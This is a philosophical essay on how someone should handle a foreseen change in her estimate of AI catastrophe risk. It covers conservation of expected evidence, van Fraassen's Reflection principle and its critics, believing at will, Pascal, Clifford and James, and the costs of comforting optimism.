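*Avoiding Certain Frustration, Reflection, and the Cable Guy Paradox* (Kierland, Monton and Ruhmkorff, 2008) shows that your probability of an afternoon arrival averages 50% at every fixed time of the day. You are sure to favor the afternoon at some moment before the installer arrives, but that moment has no fixed time. Choosing a moment when he hasn't arrived leaves out all the cases in which he has.

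Hájek's own solution was that the rule applies to particular times, and there is no particular time at which you are certain to favor the afternoon. Kierland and colleagues think it matters more that you can't predict a specific credence. The installer might come one second after eight, so you can't be certain that your credence in a morning arrival will fall to any particular number below 50%, even 49.9%. If you lowered your credence today to anticipate the change, you could easily lower it too far. But they argue that if you were certain of reaching exactly 40% at some unknown future time, and were perfectly rational and expected to remain so, your credence should already be 40%.

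If the planner is certain that learning from evidence will eventually bring her estimate down to 15%, it should be 15% now, even if she doesn't know when she would get there. She can, however, be certain that her estimate will at some moment be slightly lower than it is today, if it falls a little with every uneventful hour.

### Moving toward the truth

The philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why you should look for evidence if you must expect your credence in every claim to stay the same on average. I. J. Good answered that evidence helps people make better decisions. *The principle of predicted improvement*, a forum essay with a proof by Mark Sellke, gives an answer that doesn't mention decisions. You should expect to become more confident of whichever claim is true, even though you can't expect to become more confident of any particular claim.

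The planner's safety test from the previous section shows how both can hold. She is at 40%, and the test will bring her to 25% or 55% with equal chances. By her current estimate, there is a 40% chance that catastrophe happens, in which case she has given the truth 40%, and a 60% chance that it doesn't, in which case she has given the truth 60%. On average, she expects to have given the truth 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 60%, which is 52%. The same calculation gives 62.5% after a pass and 50.5% after a failure, or 56.5% on average. The test is worth having because it raises this average, even though it leaves her expected estimate of catastrophe at 40%.

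Francetich and Kreps showed that a person's credence in a true hypothesis should rise on average. *Posterior Probabilities* (2020) proves the stronger result that an observer who knows the hypothesis is true will give her at least as high a chance of reaching any particular high level of confidence in it as she gives herself. Her next update may well lower her credence, though, as in the loaded die example.

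These results imply that people who think catastrophe unlikely should usually expect new evidence to make them calmer, even before the question is settled. Someone at 5% believes there is a 95% chance that the world is safe, so if she lives to find out, she should expect good news. She can test her 5% by asking whether she really expects the evidence to calm her. Many people who give low estimates may instead expect the next few years of AI to frighten them.

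Someone who expects her estimate to rise if AGI arrives may be reasoning correctly. If she thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, her estimate is 5% now and will rise to 10% if AGI arrives. But if she expects her estimate to be 40% then, it should be at least 20% now.

The planner has more reason to expect relief, because at 40% she thinks a safe outcome is more likely than a catastrophe. If she could learn the answer tomorrow, her estimate would have a 60% chance of dropping to zero and a 40% chance of rising to 100%.

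### The bad news that would balance the relief

Each person in these examples who foresees a likely fall can name the unlikely event that would cause a rise. The man with the ten-year estimate would raise it if the catastrophe happened. The person waiting for the cable guy grows less confident with every minute that he will come in the morning, but would become certain if he rang the doorbell before noon. The planner should likewise be able to say what she could learn this month that would make her more afraid, how likely she is to learn it, and how afraid it would make her.

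She might answer that there is a 10% chance of a leading laboratory reporting that one of its systems had escaped its controls, and that such a report would raise her estimate to 70%. That possibility contributes seven points to her present estimate of 40%. The other 33 points must come from the 90% chance of no such report, so her estimate in that case should average 36.7%. She can be 90% confident of some relief, but it should average only about three points, not the 25 she was hoping for.

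The bad news can simply be the absence of a sign, as it is on the river. If the planner is counting on a reassuring safety study, a month without one is bad news, and she should expect to end that month more worried than she began it.

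## Whether to trust the estimate one foresees holding

The averaging rule applies only to someone who is certain that she will conditionalize on true evidence. The planner can escape it by admitting that she isn't certain. She will be tired, she may skim what she reads, and she badly wants the lower number, so something other than evidence could lower her estimate.

Van Fraassen's principle does. In *Belief and the Will* (1984) he argued that a rational person's credence in H, on the supposition that she will later have credence x in it, must be x already:

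P(H | my later credence in H will be x) = x

He called this Reflection. Someone who obeys it treats her later self as an expert. If she is certain her estimate will be 15% next month, it must be 15% today. If she is unsure what it will be, today's estimate must equal the average of the possible estimates, weighted by their probability. The formula makes no exception for people who expect to reason badly, so it needs a defence that the theorem didn't, one that justifies trusting oneself that far.

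### Bets that lose whatever happens

In 1984 van Fraassen defended Reflection with a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the person accepting them but together guarantee her a loss. An invented horse race illustrates the method. A man gives a horse a 50% chance of winning tomorrow. He also thinks there is a 50% chance that a persuasive friend will have talked him up to 80% by morning. He has no trust in the friend's tips, so even on the supposition that he ends up at 80%, he now gives the horse 50%, which violates Reflection because Reflection requires him to give it 80% on that supposition.

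A bookmaker offers the man two deals tonight, and both look fair to him. In the first, he sells the bookmaker a ticket for $50 that pays $100 if the horse wins. The sale is cancelled unless his estimate reaches 80%. In the second, he bets $15 at even odds that his estimate will reach 80%. If it doesn't, the sale is cancelled and he loses the $15 bet. If it does, he now thinks the ticket is worth $80 and buys it back at that price. He loses $30 on the ticket and wins $15 on the bet, so he is again down $15, whether or not the horse wins.

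The planner is easier to exploit because she is certain what her later estimate will be. When her estimate is 40%, she pays $40 for a ticket worth $100 if catastrophe comes. A month later, when her estimate is 15%, she sells the ticket for $15. She has lost $25 whether or not catastrophe comes, and she could have foreseen the loss when she bought the ticket.

Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, illustrates the trick with a small boy's toys. Pierino thinks one block is worth three marbles and knows that in a year he will think one marble is worth three blocks. He trades three marbles for one block now and gives nine blocks next year to get the marbles back, which leaves him eight blocks poorer. If his enjoyment of the extra block in the meantime makes up for the loss, then the first exchange wasn't even in his eyes. If he will refuse the second exchange,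 then he won't have the preferences he is certain he will have.

Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher both argued that someone who foresees the whole series of bets will decline the first one. In *Diachronic Rationality* (1992), Maher also denied that rationality requires Reflection. According to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016), betting arguments that stretch over time are especially controversial partly because they seem to prove too much. David Lewis used one to support conditionalization, and van Fraassen used a similar one to support Reflection, which many people who accept conditionalization don't accept.

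A more basic problem with the planner's ticket is that nobody would be left to collect on it after human extinction. It is therefore worth almost nothing to her at any p(doom), and her 40% estimate gives her no reason to pay $40 for it.

By 1995 van Fraassen had himself dropped the betting argument, because he thought it relied on a model of decision-making that was quite possibly too simple. He replaced it with an example that involves no bets. Piero, a weather forecaster, announces a 50% chance of rain on the six o'clock news and will revise the figure overnight for the morning bulletin. Someone reads his manual and finds that every possible set of overnight data would lead him to a figure below 20%. A listener deciding tonight whether to take an umbrella tomorrow normally treats the evening forecast as the best available guess at the morning one, but Piero's 50% is a bad guess because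 his own procedures guarantee a lower figure.

Van Fraassen draws a more modest principle from this case, General Reflection, which requires a person's present opinion to lie within the range of opinions she thinks she might come to hold. For the planner, this is the same test as Huttegger's condition, and she fails it if every figure she foresees is below 40%. The principle also covers people with no exact number. Someone who will say only that the chance of catastrophe is "somewhere between a quarter and a half" violates it if she is sure that she will put the chance below a fifth next month.

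The forecaster is a much better analogy for p(doom) than the bookmaker, since people use these estimates to make plans. But Piero's morning forecast is more reliable than his evening one because he gets new weather data overnight. If he instead drank a bottle of brandy every night and always woke up predicting sunshine, his listeners would do better to keep to the evening forecast.

### Sirens, drugs and forgotten dinners

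Critics of Reflection based their objections on that gap. For example, Ulysses knows that while he hears the Sirens, he will be convinced that steering toward the rocks leads to peace and happiness. He has no reason to believe this beforehand, so he has his crew tie him to the mast to keep him from acting on it.

In 1991 the philosopher David Christensen imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you were certain that you would take it before tomorrow, Reflection would require you to be 99% confident today that you can fly. Christensen concluded that obeying the principle in some cases would be "downright stupid". William Talbott made the same point that year with an example of ordinary forgetting. If you are eating spaghetti for dinner, it would be foolish to doubt it now because you will one day forget the meal.

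Fear can also make a foreseen estimate unreliable. Someone with a phobia of flying may correctly judge at home that a crash is extremely unlikely, yet know that she will think it far more likely once she is on the plane. Knowing this gives her no reason to raise her estimate beforehand.

In all these cases, a person can predict her later credence and has good reason to ignore the prediction. The planner may be in the same position, because her wish to sleep at night, rather than evidence, could bring her estimate to 15%.

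### Van Fraassen's defence

Van Fraassen denied that these cases refute the principle. He replied in part that some later states contain no opinions. A person in a coma has none, and someone who talks in her sleep or repeats what a torturer dictates isn't expressing hers. In his view, Reflection applies only to later opinions that a person now recognizes as her own, so it doesn't cover opinions caused by a strong enough drug.

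He treats forgotten meals differently. In his example he eats a croissant for breakfast, and he thinks that a year later he should have a definite opinion about how often he used to eat croissants, but not about whether he ate one on any particular morning. An opinion that vague doesn't conflict with anything he believes today. This answer seems to me to work only for people who are unusually careful not to form definite opinions about meals they have forgotten.

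 Most people would use the frequency as their credence, as Talbott's diner does.

Van Fraassen's main reply concerns integrity. A scientist who rejects materialism, the view that everything is physical, might show with her team that a dietary deficiency causes belief in it, and then learn that her own diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. A bystander would predict her conversion. Van Fraassen thinks she should respond by resolving to change her mind only for good reasons. She may come to feel more sympathy for materialism, but she doesn't have to treat that feeling as her considered opinion. He compares this with people who predict rain from the ache of their chilblains and, when the chilblains get worse, start to wait for a stronger ache before predicting it.

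This rests on his voluntarism, the view that stating a credence is partly making a commitment, as a promise is, and not merely describing one's own mind. In one of his examples, a woman answers a marriage proposal by saying that she fully intends to marry the suitor and that, according to statistics, 78% of such intentions lead to a wedding when nothing outside the person's control interferes. Her answer may be true, but it lacks the commitment the suitor asked for. The planner sounds rather like her when she says, "I'm at 40%, and I'll have talked myself down to 15% by next month," because she is forecasting her opinion as if she had no part in forming it.

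Maher objected that anyone who wants to satisfy Reflection should be glad to take a drug that makes her certain which horse will win. Van Fraassen answers that if you already think a way of changing your mind will make your estimates less accurate, you are committed to not using it. That reply counts directly against the planner's first plan, which is to simply adopt the lower number.

Green and Hitchcock (1994), in *Reflections on reflection*, agree that Reflection is less counterintuitive than it looks once people interpret it properly. But they argue that it makes sense even if statements of credence merely describe the speaker, and that voluntarism is not especially well suited to explaining it. Their model of someone who obeys Reflection is "Rational Joe", who knows that he sometimes misjudges his evidence. He corrects the mistakes he notices and expects to overrate a claim as much as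 he underrates it, so he can trust his later credence on average.

Most people know of faults in themselves that they can't correct. Briggs compares people who imitate Joe despite such faults to people who adopt the angels' policy of never apologizing without having the angels' virtues. The integrity defence has the same problem. The planner can sincerely resolve to weigh the evidence fairly all month, but her resolution is a reason to trust next month's estimate only if she tends to keep such resolutions.

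Van Fraassen concedes that a person can foresee that she will be able to manage her opinions rationally and will give in to temptation anyway, just as someone can foresee cheating on his taxes while thinking it wrong. He even calls irrationality human, normal and, other things being equal, permissible, but he won't call the resulting opinions coherent. He likens them to the sentence "It will rain tomorrow, and I don't believe that it will", which may well be true but which nobody can coherently believe.

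### Repairing the principle

Briggs thinks this runs together two different faults. Suppose a woman gives catastrophe 50% and its absence 60%, and that tickets pay out even after a catastrophe. She will pay $110 for a pair of tickets of which exactly one pays $100, so she loses $10 however her opinions develop. Briggs calls this fault incoherence. The planner loses her $25 only because she will later be willing to sell at $15, which she wouldn't be if she kept her 40% estimate. Briggs calls her fault self-doubt, meaning that she suspects herself of incoherence. Briggs thinks self-doubt is often right. If kidnappers are about to force LSQ on you, for example, you ought to doubt what you will believe tomorrow.

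Christensen had gone further and compared a conflict between a person's credences today and tomorrow to a disagreement between two people, which needn't involve a mistake by either. Briggs rejects the comparison because, to plan or carry an inference through, a person must be able to count on her earlier and later opinions fitting together better than two strangers' opinions do.

Briggs therefore limits the principle to people who meet the averaging rule's conditions, above all that they are certain they will conditionalize on true evidence. This restricted version, Qualified Reflection, no longer applies to Ulysses, the drug or the nervous flyer.

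Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, reaches a similar conclusion by treating the later self as one advisor among others. If you defer completely to an advisor's judgment, you should believe roughly what you expect she would believe if she had all your evidence as well as her own. This handles the spaghetti case, because your later self would be nearly certain about tonight's dinner if somebody reminded her of what you can now see. Likewise, a planner who expects to forget the alarming half of her reading should ask what she would think next month with this month's notes in front of her.

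These repairs don't help people who don't know exactly what they believe. Aaron Bronfman accepts the intuitive case for Reflection, that someone who expects to reason well and gain information should defer to her later self. He points out that the formal arguments also assume people know their own beliefs perfectly, which has no obvious bearing on the intuitive case, and he proposes assuming self-trust instead. This change should help anyone whose p(doom) is a gut feeling. Van Fraassen's *Reflection and conditionalization* (2023) comments on work by Michael Rescorla that also weakens the assumption of self-knowledge.

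### The planner's dilemma

With the repaired principle, the objection to the planner becomes a short argument:

1. The planner is at 40% and expects to be at 15% in a month.
2. Either she expects better information or better judgment to bring her there, or she doesn't.
3. If she does, her credence should already be 15%.
4. If she doesn't, the coming 15% resembles the effect of the drug, and she has no reason to think it more accurate than her 40%.
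5. She therefore can't keep the 40% today and look forward to the 15% as a more accurate estimate.

Premise 1 is false of many people who talk like the planner. Some mean only that a fall is likely, which an unlikely but larger rise can balance. Others have no definite number. If the planner uses "40%" as shorthand for "anywhere from 10% to 50%", she already takes 15% seriously and expects only to narrow that range. She escapes the dilemma, but she has to stop describing the change as a fall from 40%.

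The third premise seems to require people to give up their views before anyone has refuted them. The philosopher Luc Bovens described a scientist at a small-town university who has what looks like strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. He knows that most scientists in his position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and that they are right to. One could plausibly object that he should keep the hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrives, since expecting evidence is different from having it.

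Briggs accepts that if the scientist is certain that true and fairly weighed evidence will bring his estimate down to 1%, it should be 1% today. This seems right, because what he knows about other small-town discoveries is itself evidence about his own. He may still have practical reasons to continue the project. Similarly, if the planner is already certain of what the reassuring studies contain and how much they should count, she can't say that she must read them before she is entitled to an estimate of 15%. She can say this if she is unsure of either, but then she can't be certain of reaching 15%.

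Better judgment is harder to use in advance than better information. She may know that an hour of careful thought would improve her estimate without knowing what she would conclude, and reasoning she hasn't yet done raises separate problems.

Premise 4 is only that she has no reason to expect 15% to be a better estimate than 40%. 15% could still turn out to be better, and the drug could leave someone with a true belief by luck. The premise also leaves open whether comfort could be a practical reason for holding a belief.

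It is also often unclear whether a foreseen change resembles the drug. Briggs imagines an agnostic considering enrolling at William James University, where all the professors believe that people may choose what to believe. The agnostic is sure a few years there would leave her 90% confident that God exists. If she thinks the university would corrupt her judgment, she should ignore the prediction. If she thinks it would make her sensitive to evidence she now misses, she should move to 90% immediately. She might also think it would do some of each.

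The planner could face the same choice about a job. Suppose she joins an AI company where nearly all her colleagues put the probability of catastrophe below 5%, and she is sure that working with them will lower her own estimate to 15%. They may know things about the technology that outsiders don't. But a low estimate also makes it easier for them to enjoy their salaries, and it will do the same for her.

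### Trusting a later self halfway

Briggs offers a formula for such mixed cases, called Distorted Reflection:

P(H | my later credence will be r) = r − D

D is the expected distortion, the average amount by which r would exceed the credence her later evidence supports. If she expects r to be too low, D is negative and the formula raises the figure.

Maher gives an example of this. Your friend Persi, a magician, is about to tell you how a fair coin landed. You are 90% sure that he knows, but he is so eloquent that he will leave you certain that he does. If he says heads, you will be certain of heads. By your current estimate, though, there is a 90% chance that he knows and a 10% chance that he is guessing, and half of his guesses would be right, so the evidence would support 95%. The distortion is five points, so supposing that you will become certain of heads, you should now be 95% confident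 of it.

Now suppose the planner is certain that her estimate next month will be 15%, but thinks there is only a 50% chance that her evidence by then will support it. She gives the other 50% to the possibility that the evidence will support 40% and wishful thinking will lower her estimate to 15%. The expected distortion is −12.5 points, so her credence today should be 27.5%, which means moving halfway from 40% to 15% now.

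If she stays at 40% while partly trusting her later self, she has to think that the evidence would support a figure above 40% whenever wishful thinking lowers her estimate.

| Chance that the 15% will be what her evidence supports | What her evidence must support otherwise, if she is to stay at 40% today |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 40% |
| 20% | 46% |
| 50% | 65% |
| 70% | 98% |

Above about 71%, no figure is high enough. Under the averaging rule, her chance of reaching 15% by learning has the same limit.

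She might object that a month of wishful thinking would give her no evidence in either direction, so that whatever she believes today would still be right. If so, her present credence c has to satisfy

c = 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × c

and the only solution is 15%. The answer is the same if she puts the chance of real reassurance at one in ten. She can't have some chance of good news, no chance of bad news, and an estimate that stays where it is.

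If no possible bad news balances the lower estimate a planner foresees holding next month, she can keep her current 40% only by distrusting that estimate completely. She then has little reason to look forward to it as a discovery, even if she expects to sleep well.

### The more frightened later self

The same tests apply when the foreseen estimate is higher. Suppose a woman puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% but is certain that she will put it at 60% after spending a week with the next generation of AI systems. People who already worry about AI may say that she should defer to her later self, who will have seen the systems at first hand, while people who don't may say that she is predicting a panic. Either description could be correct, and the direction of the change doesn't settle which one is.

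It would help to know how her estimate would change if the systems turned out to be dull. A nervous flyer's estimate of a crash goes up on every flight, smooth or rough, so the rise isn't evidence about the aircraft. If the woman would reach 60% after a week with any new system, her fear isn't a response to what the system can do, but it may be if a disappointing system would take her down to 5%. The planner can test her expected calm the same way, by asking whether any sort of month would fail to produce it.

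Being close to a danger can improve someone's understanding of it without improving their estimate of its probability. A volunteer who leaves for a war may say sincerely that he expects some of his friends to die. In the trenches he learns what that means and becomes far more afraid. He is a better judge of how bad such a death is, but he may be no better than a clerk with the casualty lists at judging how likely it is, unless he has seen something the lists leave out.

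Even if the woman partly distrusts the estimate she foresees holding, she should still raise her estimate today. Suppose she thinks that panic will account for 20 points of her future 60%, and that the evidence will support only 40%. Distorted Reflection then implies that her estimate should be 40% now, twice her present 20%. A planner applies two standards if she dismisses her foreseen fear entirely because some of it will be panic, but takes her foreseen calm at face value.

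These calculations use the credences a person has today, including her credences about which of her states of mind are reliable. That suits Ulysses, who is sober when he makes his plans. But someone lying awake with a catastrophe estimate of 40% may be the one whose judgment is impaired. If she is convinced that only frightened people see the danger clearly, she can apply Briggs's formula correctly and conclude that her rested self will be complacent. To test that conviction, she would need some record of how she judges in each mood, such as forecasts about smaller matters, some made when frightened and others when rested, whose outcomes are now known.

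## Adopting a lower estimate because it comforts

Under plan (a), the planner lowers her estimate from 40% to 15% on the first of next month. She has no reason to expect 15% to be more accurate, but she may not be aiming for accuracy. She wants to sleep, and she may think that is a good enough reason to believe something. We should ask whether she can do this before asking whether she is entitled to.

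### Whether anyone can believe at will

Suppose someone offers you $500 million to believe, right now, that the United States is still a colony of Great Britain. However much you want the money, you would probably find that you can't do it. The philosopher William Alston, who suggested this test, thought that he had no such power and doubted that anyone does. Boespflug and Jackson (2024), in *Doxastic Voluntarism*, report that most contemporary philosophers also deny that we can directly control our beliefs the way we can choose to picture a pink elephant. Kant thought the idea of such control absurd. He wrote that if the will could act directly on our convictions, we would constantly invent happy illusions about our condition and take them for the truth.

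This might be only a fact about human psychology, like our inability to stop hiccups by deciding to. In the 1970s, Bernard Williams argued that it follows from what belief is:

1. To believe something is to believe that it is true.
2. If I could believe things at will, I could do so whether or not they were true, and I would know this about myself.
3. I would then have to regard a claim as true while knowing that I had come to believe it without any regard for its truth.

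Williams thought that nobody could, in full consciousness, choose to believe something regardless of whether it was true. His critics mostly attack his assumption that anyone with this power would know they had it. Barbara Winters pointed out that a person could have the power without knowing it, and Jonathan Bennett imagined a people, the Credamites, who occasionally will themselves into a belief and instantly forget having done so. Winters defended a narrower claim, that you can't believe something while also believing that your belief arose, and persists, in a way that has no connection with its truth.

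The narrower claim is enough to cause trouble for the planner, who has set a date for lowering her estimate. These arguments concern outright belief, and Boespflug and Jackson describe control over credences as underexplored, but the difficulty seems much the same. On the first of the month she can say "15%" and write it in her diary, but her credence is still 40% if a catastrophe seems to her as likely as drawing a red marble from a bag of 100 marbles, 40 of them red.

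She may have a little more freedom where the evidence is unclear. In *Voluntary Belief on a Reasonable Basis*, Nickel (2010) gives the example of someone who has lived for three years beside railway tracks that seem to be out of use, then one morning hears a whistle and feels the vibration of a locomotive. That person could reasonably conclude that a train is nearby or suspend judgment until they have looked. Nickel argues that either choice is voluntary. But in his cases people choose by deciding how far to trust the evidence, not by considering the benefits of believing.

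Evidence about AI catastrophe is unclear. Suppose that careful people with the planner's evidence could reasonably reach estimates anywhere from 30% to 45%. She might then be able to settle on 30% by trusting the reassuring arguments more, but that would still be twice the 15% she wants.

### Pascal's advice

People can influence their beliefs gradually. The best-known advice on doing this is in Pascal's *Pensées*, from the seventeenth century. Pascal argues that reason can't settle whether God exists and that believing is the better bet, because the believer stands to gain an eternity of happiness. His imagined listener accepts this but protests that he is "so made" that he cannot believe. Pascal tells him to behave like a believer, taking holy water and having masses said, because this will naturally make him believe and deaden his "acuteness". The listener replies that this is what he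 is afraid of, and Pascal asks him what he has to lose.

The planner could take similar steps. She could start paying into a pension, stop following AI news and spend her evenings with friends who find the subject silly. After a year, her estimate might well be 15%, but it could also be 35% or 2%, since the method gives her no way to aim at a particular figure. Boespflug and Jackson compare long-range control over a belief to getting fit for a marathon, and think that Pascal's would-be believer may have only a weaker influence that often fails.

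She also has more to lose than Pascal thinks his listener does. Pascal assumes that reason can't settle whether God exists and that the reward for believing is infinite. Her 40% is already a rough judgment about the evidence, and her reward is better sleep. If the treatment works by dulling her judgment, she will also be worse at judging the next safety report, and perhaps her doctor's advice.

Even if she succeeds in lowering her estimate to 15%, she may remember how she did it. The philosopher Jon Elster, following Williams, held that nobody can believe something while also believing that they hold the belief because they decided to. On this view, she has to forget what she did or deceive herself about it.

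Cook (1987), in *Deciding to Believe Without Self-Deception*, offers a counterexample. Nick, an ambitious biology student at a small fundamentalist college, is a creationist and knows that this will ruin his career. He doesn't want to live as a hypocrite, so he decides to believe in evolution. He goes to Harvard for graduate school, expecting the prestige of his teachers and the strain of constantly using evolutionary assumptions to change his mind. Six years later he accepts the theory, remembers the whole scheme, and is amused that he once thought he needed it to believe something so obvious.

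Nick's belief survives because his standards of evidence have changed too. As a student, he put scripture first and expected Harvard to tempt him away from it. As a graduate, he thinks his earlier creationism came from ignorance and social pressure. At each stage he can explain away the opinion he holds at the other, so the memory doesn't disturb him. Cook insists that the example doesn't depend on evolution being true, and that an evolutionary biologist with strong enough motives could turn himself into a creationist in the same way.

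To follow Nick's example, a planner would have to come to see her old estimate of 40% as the product of alarming podcasts and frightened friends. She could then remember everything and stay calm. But plan (a) changes only her estimate. If she keeps her old standards, then whenever she remembers why she lowered it to 15%, she will be unable to say why it shouldn't be 40%. This may have happened to the person on the 2026 forum whose coping reasons stopped convincing them within weeks.

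### The shipowner

*The Ethics of Belief*, an 1877 essay by the mathematician William Clifford, describes a shipowner who talks himself into a comforting belief. He is about to send an old, poorly built ship to sea, full of emigrants. He suspects that it isn't seaworthy, and both the doubt and the expense of an overhaul make him unhappy. He reminds himself that the ship has come safely through many voyages and storms, trusts in Providence, and dismisses his suspicions about builders as ungenerous. In the end he sincerely believes that the ship is safe, and he watches it leave with a light heart. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

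Clifford holds the shipowner guilty of the deaths, and would hold him just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford agrees that the shipowner should have had the ship inspected even if he believed she was safe, but he faults the belief too, because a man who already holds a belief, or even wants to hold it, can't investigate it as fairly as someone in real doubt.

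The planner is in a similar position, because her new estimate of 15% would affect how she reads the next piece of evidence. A worrying report would seem less credible to her than it would have at 40%, so she would be slower to discover that she had been wrong to lower it.

The literature graduate who spent her evenings looking up other people's estimates might object that, unlike Clifford's shipowner, she has no passengers. She could see nothing useful to do about AI, and her calm would have endangered nobody. Clifford allows no such exception, because he holds that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". He thinks no belief is private, since even a villager talking in the alehouse can help keep a superstition alive. He also compares comfortable belief to theft. The owner may never miss the money, but the thief has made himself dishonest,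 and people who believe things because they are pleasant make themselves credulous.

That seems too strong for someone whose only aim is to stop crying at night, but the argument about character still has some force. A person who has lowered a frightening estimate because they wanted it to be lower will find it harder to trust the next low estimate.

### What James allowed

The planner's most obvious source of permission is William James's *The Will to Believe*, his 1896 reply to Clifford. James thinks that we have two separate duties, to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that Clifford cares only about the second. He compares Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound. James says that someone who refuses to believe until the evidence is in lets her fear of being fooled outweigh her hope of being right. He sees no proof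 that "dupery through hope is so much worse than dupery through fear".

The planner will like that sentence, but James attaches conditions to it. The choice between two hypotheses must be living, meaning both have some appeal to the person choosing. It must be momentous, like an invitation to join a polar expedition, which won't come twice. It must also be forced, so that she can't avoid choosing, and by its nature impossible to decide on intellectual grounds. Under those conditions, leaving the question open is itself a choice and risks missing the truth just as a decision would.

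Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is a living and momentous question for the planner, but not a forced one. James writes about choosing between believing and not believing, whereas she can hold a credence in between, as she already does at 40%. Some of her practical choices may be forced, such as whether to have a child while she still can, but she can make those without changing her estimate. Evidence also bears on the question, even if it arrives slowly. James says that in dealing with nature we are "recorders, not makers, of the truth", and he advises keeping a sceptical balance.

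Henry Jackman argues that these restrictions show James was not simply recommending whatever belief brings the most benefit. If James had been arguing from benefit alone, he would have had no reason to set limits on the evidence or to exclude make-believe and self-deception. Yet he objected when people proposed "The Will to Deceive" and "The Will to Make Believe" as better titles for his essay.

### Comfort as a reason

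The planner may find more support from philosophers who defend practical reasons for belief without James's conditions. These philosophers are usually called pragmatists. Their opponents, called evidentialists, think that only evidence can be a reason for belief.

Conservation of expected evidence doesn't settle this dispute. Of the planner's 100 equally likely cases, 40 end in catastrophe. She would sleep better with an estimate of 15% in all 100, so that fact rules out none of them, and conditionalizing on it leaves her estimate at 40%. A pragmatist can accept all of this and still hold that evidence isn't the only thing to consider. The theorem therefore implies that the planner can't present her 15% as what the evidence supports, but it doesn't show that comfort is worthless as a reason.

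Evidentialists need a further argument. Nishi Shah starts from how people deliberate. When you ask yourself whether to believe that it is raining, you immediately turn to whether it is raining, and you look out of the window. If the planner asks how confident she should be of a catastrophe, she likewise thinks about AI systems and governments. She doesn't consider her insomnia, because it doesn't help answer the question.

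Kelly (2002), in *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes*, gives the example of an athlete with overwhelming evidence that she will do badly. Expecting to do badly will make her do worse, so she can foresee that her belief will frustrate her own goals. That would be a sign of irrationality in an action, but the belief still seems perfectly rational, and Kelly remarks that her rationality is part of her problem.

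He separates the belief from the steps a person takes to acquire it. It can be rational to cause yourself to hold an irrational belief, just as it can be rational to cause yourself to act irrationally. If a hypnotist could lower the planner's estimate to 15% and nothing important depended on it, booking the appointment might be sensible, but her new estimate would still be irrational.

Maguire and Woods, in *The Game of Belief*, note that opponents of pragmatism commonly argue that apparent practical reasons for a belief are really reasons for something else, such as wanting the belief, trying to acquire it or behaving as though one had it. On this view, the planner's insomnia is a good reason to wish her estimate were 15%, and perhaps to live as if it were, but it isn't a reason to hold that estimate.

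Susanna Rinard, a pragmatist, replies that belief deserves no special treatment. She thinks the pleasure of a walk is a reason to take it, not merely a reason to want to take it, and that the benefits of a belief should count in the same way. Andrew Reisner holds that there are both evidential and practical reasons for belief, and that the practical ones can sometimes decide what a person ought to believe.

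Anyone who accepts both evidential and practical reasons for belief has to explain how they combine, and Berker (2018), in *A Combinatorial Argument against Practical Reasons for Belief*, argues that no good explanation is available. Ties illustrate the difficulty. If your evidence that a guest is coming by train exactly balances your evidence that he is coming by bus, you should suspend judgment, but if two restaurants are equally good, you may pick either. Because ties work differently in the two cases, it is hard to weigh evidence and benefits on one scale.

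I find the evidentialists more convincing about what makes a credence reasonable. The disagreement matters less to the planner than it may seem, though, because Kelly and Rinard would both want to know how believing 15% would affect her life. Kelly would let her see the hypnotist if the benefits were large enough, and Rinard would tell her to keep the 40% if lowering it would do enough harm.

### What optimism costs

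In *Optimal Expectations* (2005), the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker ask which beliefs would give a person the most well-being overall. People enjoy looking forward to good things and suffer from dreading bad ones, so an optimistic belief makes them happier before anything has happened. Brunnermeier and Parker weigh that benefit against the worse decisions the belief leads to.

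A much simpler model than theirs shows the main idea. Let p be the estimate that the planner's evidence supports and q the lower one she adopts. Each point of distortion brings her the same amount of relief, a, so her total relief is a(p − q). The loss from worse decisions grows with the square of the distortion, and we can write it as (c/2)(p − q)², where c is larger the more her decisions depend on her estimate. Her net benefit is

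a(p − q) − (c/2)(p − q)²

Each small step that lowers q further below p adds relief at a constant rate a and loss at a rate c(p − q), which starts at zero and grows. The best distortion is p − q = a/c, where the two rates are equal. Beyond that, each further step adds more loss than relief.

Suppose that each percentage point brings two units of relief and that c is 0.2.

| Points below what the evidence supports | Relief | Loss from worse decisions | Net benefit |
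| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 25 | 50 | 62.5 | −12.5 |

The planner does best by lowering her estimate ten points, from 40% to 30%. Lowering it to 15%, as she plans, would leave her worse off than staying at 40%. Some optimism is better than none in any model of this form, but these figures are invented, and someone who cared more about sleep or had fewer decisions to make could justify a larger drop.

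This happens because the loss is squared. If she has already made the best choices for an estimate of 40%, a small shift in the estimate either way makes her choices only very slightly worse, and a shift twice as large does about four times as much harm. Relief doesn't start this slowly, so the first bit of optimism comforts her but barely worsens her choices.

Real choices are often less smooth. Suppose the planner can spend a year on AI safety work. By her own values, she would give up 30 units to do it, and the work would be worth 100 if the world is headed for catastrophe and nothing if it isn't. The work is therefore worth doing at any estimate above 30%. At 40%, its expected value is 40 − 30 = 10 units. If she talks herself down to 31%, she still does the work and loses nothing, but at 29% she turns it down and loses all ten units. Her optimism can seem harmless for a long time and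 then lead to a large loss when she has one big decision to make.

A distorted estimate may also harm other people. Clifford's shipowner had insurance, so a sinking would cost him little, and if he considered only his own well-being, he would do best to be very optimistic. Counting the harm to the emigrants makes c very large. If c is 20 instead of 0.2 for an official whose estimate helps determine how strictly a country regulates AI, the best distortion falls from ten points to a tenth of a point. The planner should include harm to others if she votes, gives money or advises anyone based on her estimate.

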